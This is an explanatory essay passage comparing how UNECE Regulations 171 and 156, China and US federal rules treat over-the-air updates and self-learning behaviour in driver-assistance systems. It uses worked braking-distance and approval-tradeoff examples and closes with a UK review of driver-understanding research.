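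The ministry met carmakers on 16 April 2025, less than three weeks after a Xiaomi car with driver assistance crashed and killed three people. According to its public summary, the ministry told them to test thoroughly, state the limits of their systems, avoid exaggeration and fulfil their duty to inform users. Press accounts also reported a ban on terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, and a requirement for approval before companies improve such systems in customers' cars. It is unclear how broadly the approval requirement applies to small updates.

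China has also prepared a mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, its term for systems that control both speed and steering. The draft the ministry published in September 2025 would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, and would apply to new models from 1 January 2027. The final requirements may differ.

Manufacturers in the United States do not need government approval before selling a car. They certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, none of which deals specifically with partial automation. A company can release a retrained braking system without asking NHTSA, and it has no general duty to tell drivers what changed. NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and can seek a recall. It does not have to follow the recommendations the NTSB made after the BlueCruise crashes.

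If a company or NHTSA determines that a car has a safety defect, the company must notify owners and offer a free remedy, which can be an over-the-air update. The duty to notify therefore depends on why the software changed, and an update that creates a new weakness may come with no recall notice until somebody identifies the weakness as a defect.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent out software to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether this was enough, since crashes had continued. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could then easily reverse. Two cars that had both received the update could therefore still behave differently.

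### A retrained system that brakes later

Suppose a manufacturer retrains its software on fleet data, and the new version brakes later and harder for stationary traffic. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes steadily at *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

At 100 km/h, a software version that brakes at 3 metres per second squared must start braking 129 metres before the stopping point, while one that brakes at 5 can wait until 77 metres. A driver used to the first version would see the updated car continue for another 51 metres, or 1.9 seconds, before it began to slow. A driver who waited for the car to brake as usual would also have less time to step in if it failed.

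Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer must notify the authority if an update changes the essential characteristics or design of the system. An update that makes the car brake later probably qualifies, though the threshold is open to interpretation. The authority can then extend the existing approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval.

Approval might not prevent the surprise. The authority would judge whether the new version aims to avoid collisions and keeps its braking manageable, but the general requirements do not specify exactly when braking must begin. They also do not compare the new version with the old one, so both could pass even if they start braking at different points.

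Under Regulation 156, the driver should have access to a notice about the update, since braking is a vehicle function. It is less clear whether "improved response to traffic" would be a sufficient description. A cautious manufacturer would write that the car now starts braking later behind stationary vehicles. If a workshop installed the same software by cable, the notice rules for over-the-air updates would not apply.

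### A gap that learning has shortened

On-board learning fits these rules badly. Suppose a system's following gap shrinks from 2.0 to 1.4 seconds as it copies its driver. UNECE defines software as digital data and instructions, so the learned gap is part of the software. But it defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change to its configuration parameters. The car has changed a parameter without receiving a package, so Regulation 156 most likely requires neither approval nor notice for the change.

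It is harder to classify a learned profile that a manufacturer stores on its servers and sends to the owner's next car. The profile is a package of data, but it may not bring a new software version. UNECE's definition does not settle this case and may not have been written with it in mind.

For a system that also steers, Regulation 171 gives the approval authority some advance control over learning. Before approval, the manufacturer must explain how the system decides what to do, list the inputs it uses with their working ranges, and state the range of control over each output. The authority can therefore examine how short a following gap the system could learn to keep. Once the vehicle model is approved, a learned change within that range should not need a new approval, because the design has not changed.

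Regulation 171 also contains a rule about following distance. The system must support drivers in keeping the distance that national traffic law requires. For cars and vans, manufacturers can satisfy this in either of two ways:

1. Show the current gap setting continuously while the system is active.
2. Tell the driver, when the system first becomes active on each trip, if the gap is set below two seconds.

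The second option would alert the driver when the learned gap first fell below two seconds. The same message could then appear at both 1.9 and 1.4 seconds, although at 110 km/h the car would be following 15 metres closer at the shorter gap. Drivers would probably stop noticing the message before the gap got that short. The first option would work better if the display showed the gap in seconds. A label such as "driving style" might also count as the current setting, but drivers would learn nothing from it about the change.

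In May 2026, UNECE delegates were considering changes to the wording of the second option, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Regulation 171 does not cover ACC without automatic steering, so even a better notice would not help drivers who use it.

The table below compares the legal treatment of the two changes.

| Rules | Retrained braking, sent over the air | Learned gap that shrinks within its permitted range |
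|---|---|---|
| Regulation 171 | Approval check if an essential characteristic changes; no specific notice to drivers | No new approval; gap display or message required if the system also steers |
| Regulation 156 | Manufacturer checks effect on approval; notice available before and after | Most likely neither |
| China's 2025 notice | Filing before release; approval change if approved parameters change | Apparently neither, though not expressly addressed |
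| US federal rules | Neither in advance; notice if it is a recall remedy | Neither, unless it amounts to a safety defect |

Learning could still create legal problems later. If a learned gap became dangerously short, regulators could treat it as a defect in the design.

### Approval before release

Prior approval gives somebody outside the company a chance to find a fault before it reaches millions of cars. It may also slow releases, which gives drivers more time with each version. To explain a change to an authority, the company must first describe it in writing, and that description could form the basis of a better notice to drivers.

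The delay also holds up safety fixes, which wait in the same queue as other changes. Companies might also save up changes and submit them together, so that drivers get fewer updates but each one alters more of the car's behaviour. Drivers would probably find ten small changes made in one night harder to learn than ten spread over a year.

An invented example shows what the balance depends on. Take ten updates:

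- One causes 20 extra crashes a month until the company withdraws it after six months. Prior approval has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it.
- Each of the other nine prevents three crashes a month. Approval delays each by two months.

On average, approval prevents 0.5 × 20 × 6 = 60 crashes, while the delays allow 9 × 3 × 2 = 54. If the company noticed the harmful update and withdrew it after one month, approval would prevent only 10 crashes, and the delays would still allow 54.

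The argument for prior approval is therefore strongest when harm would take a long time to detect. Drivers' outdated expectations may well cause such harm, since crashes are rare and a car's records do not show what its driver expected. But approval helps only if the authority checks whether the software still does what drivers expect. Checking only that a new braking system meets the minimum standard would delay the update without revealing that the system now fails in places where drivers rely on it.

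A narrow repair is less likely to surprise drivers than broad retraining, so a company could release a repair for a known, serious fault at once and submit the evidence afterwards. For a retrained network, the authority could ask for a list of new failures, then decide whether drivers need a warning or the company needs to revise the update. Companies would have an incentive to call every update a repair, so the authority would need to check those claims.

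### What governments know about drivers

The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) indicates how much evidence regulators have. The UK government commissioned the review to help it write rules for the systems that Regulation 171 covers. The review includes 59 studies of Level 2 systems, 30 of them with real-world driving and 21 in simulators.

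Some problems are regarded as fairly well established. Drivers often overestimate what their systems can do and are unsure how much control they have. In one survey of more than 700 people, only 9 per cent knew that Tesla's Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. In a study that compared partial automation with a much more capable mode, only 10 per cent of participants correctly understood both the modes and their own responsibilities. The evidence on workload is mixed. Some studies found drivers as engaged as in manual driving, and others found them less engaged.

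The research has large gaps. Only one of the 59 studies was done in the UK, and only five followed drivers in everyday use for long periods. The Department for Transport warns policymakers against relying too heavily on this research for newer systems, especially those that start manoeuvres by themselves. It calls for long-term studies on varied roads and with more varied drivers.

The review's research questions cover differences between hands-on and hands-free systems, kinds of driver monitoring, road types and countries, but not what happens when a system changes after its owner has learned to use it. Regulators have good evidence that drivers misunderstand partial automation, but very little on whether the update notices that Regulation 156 requires make any difference.
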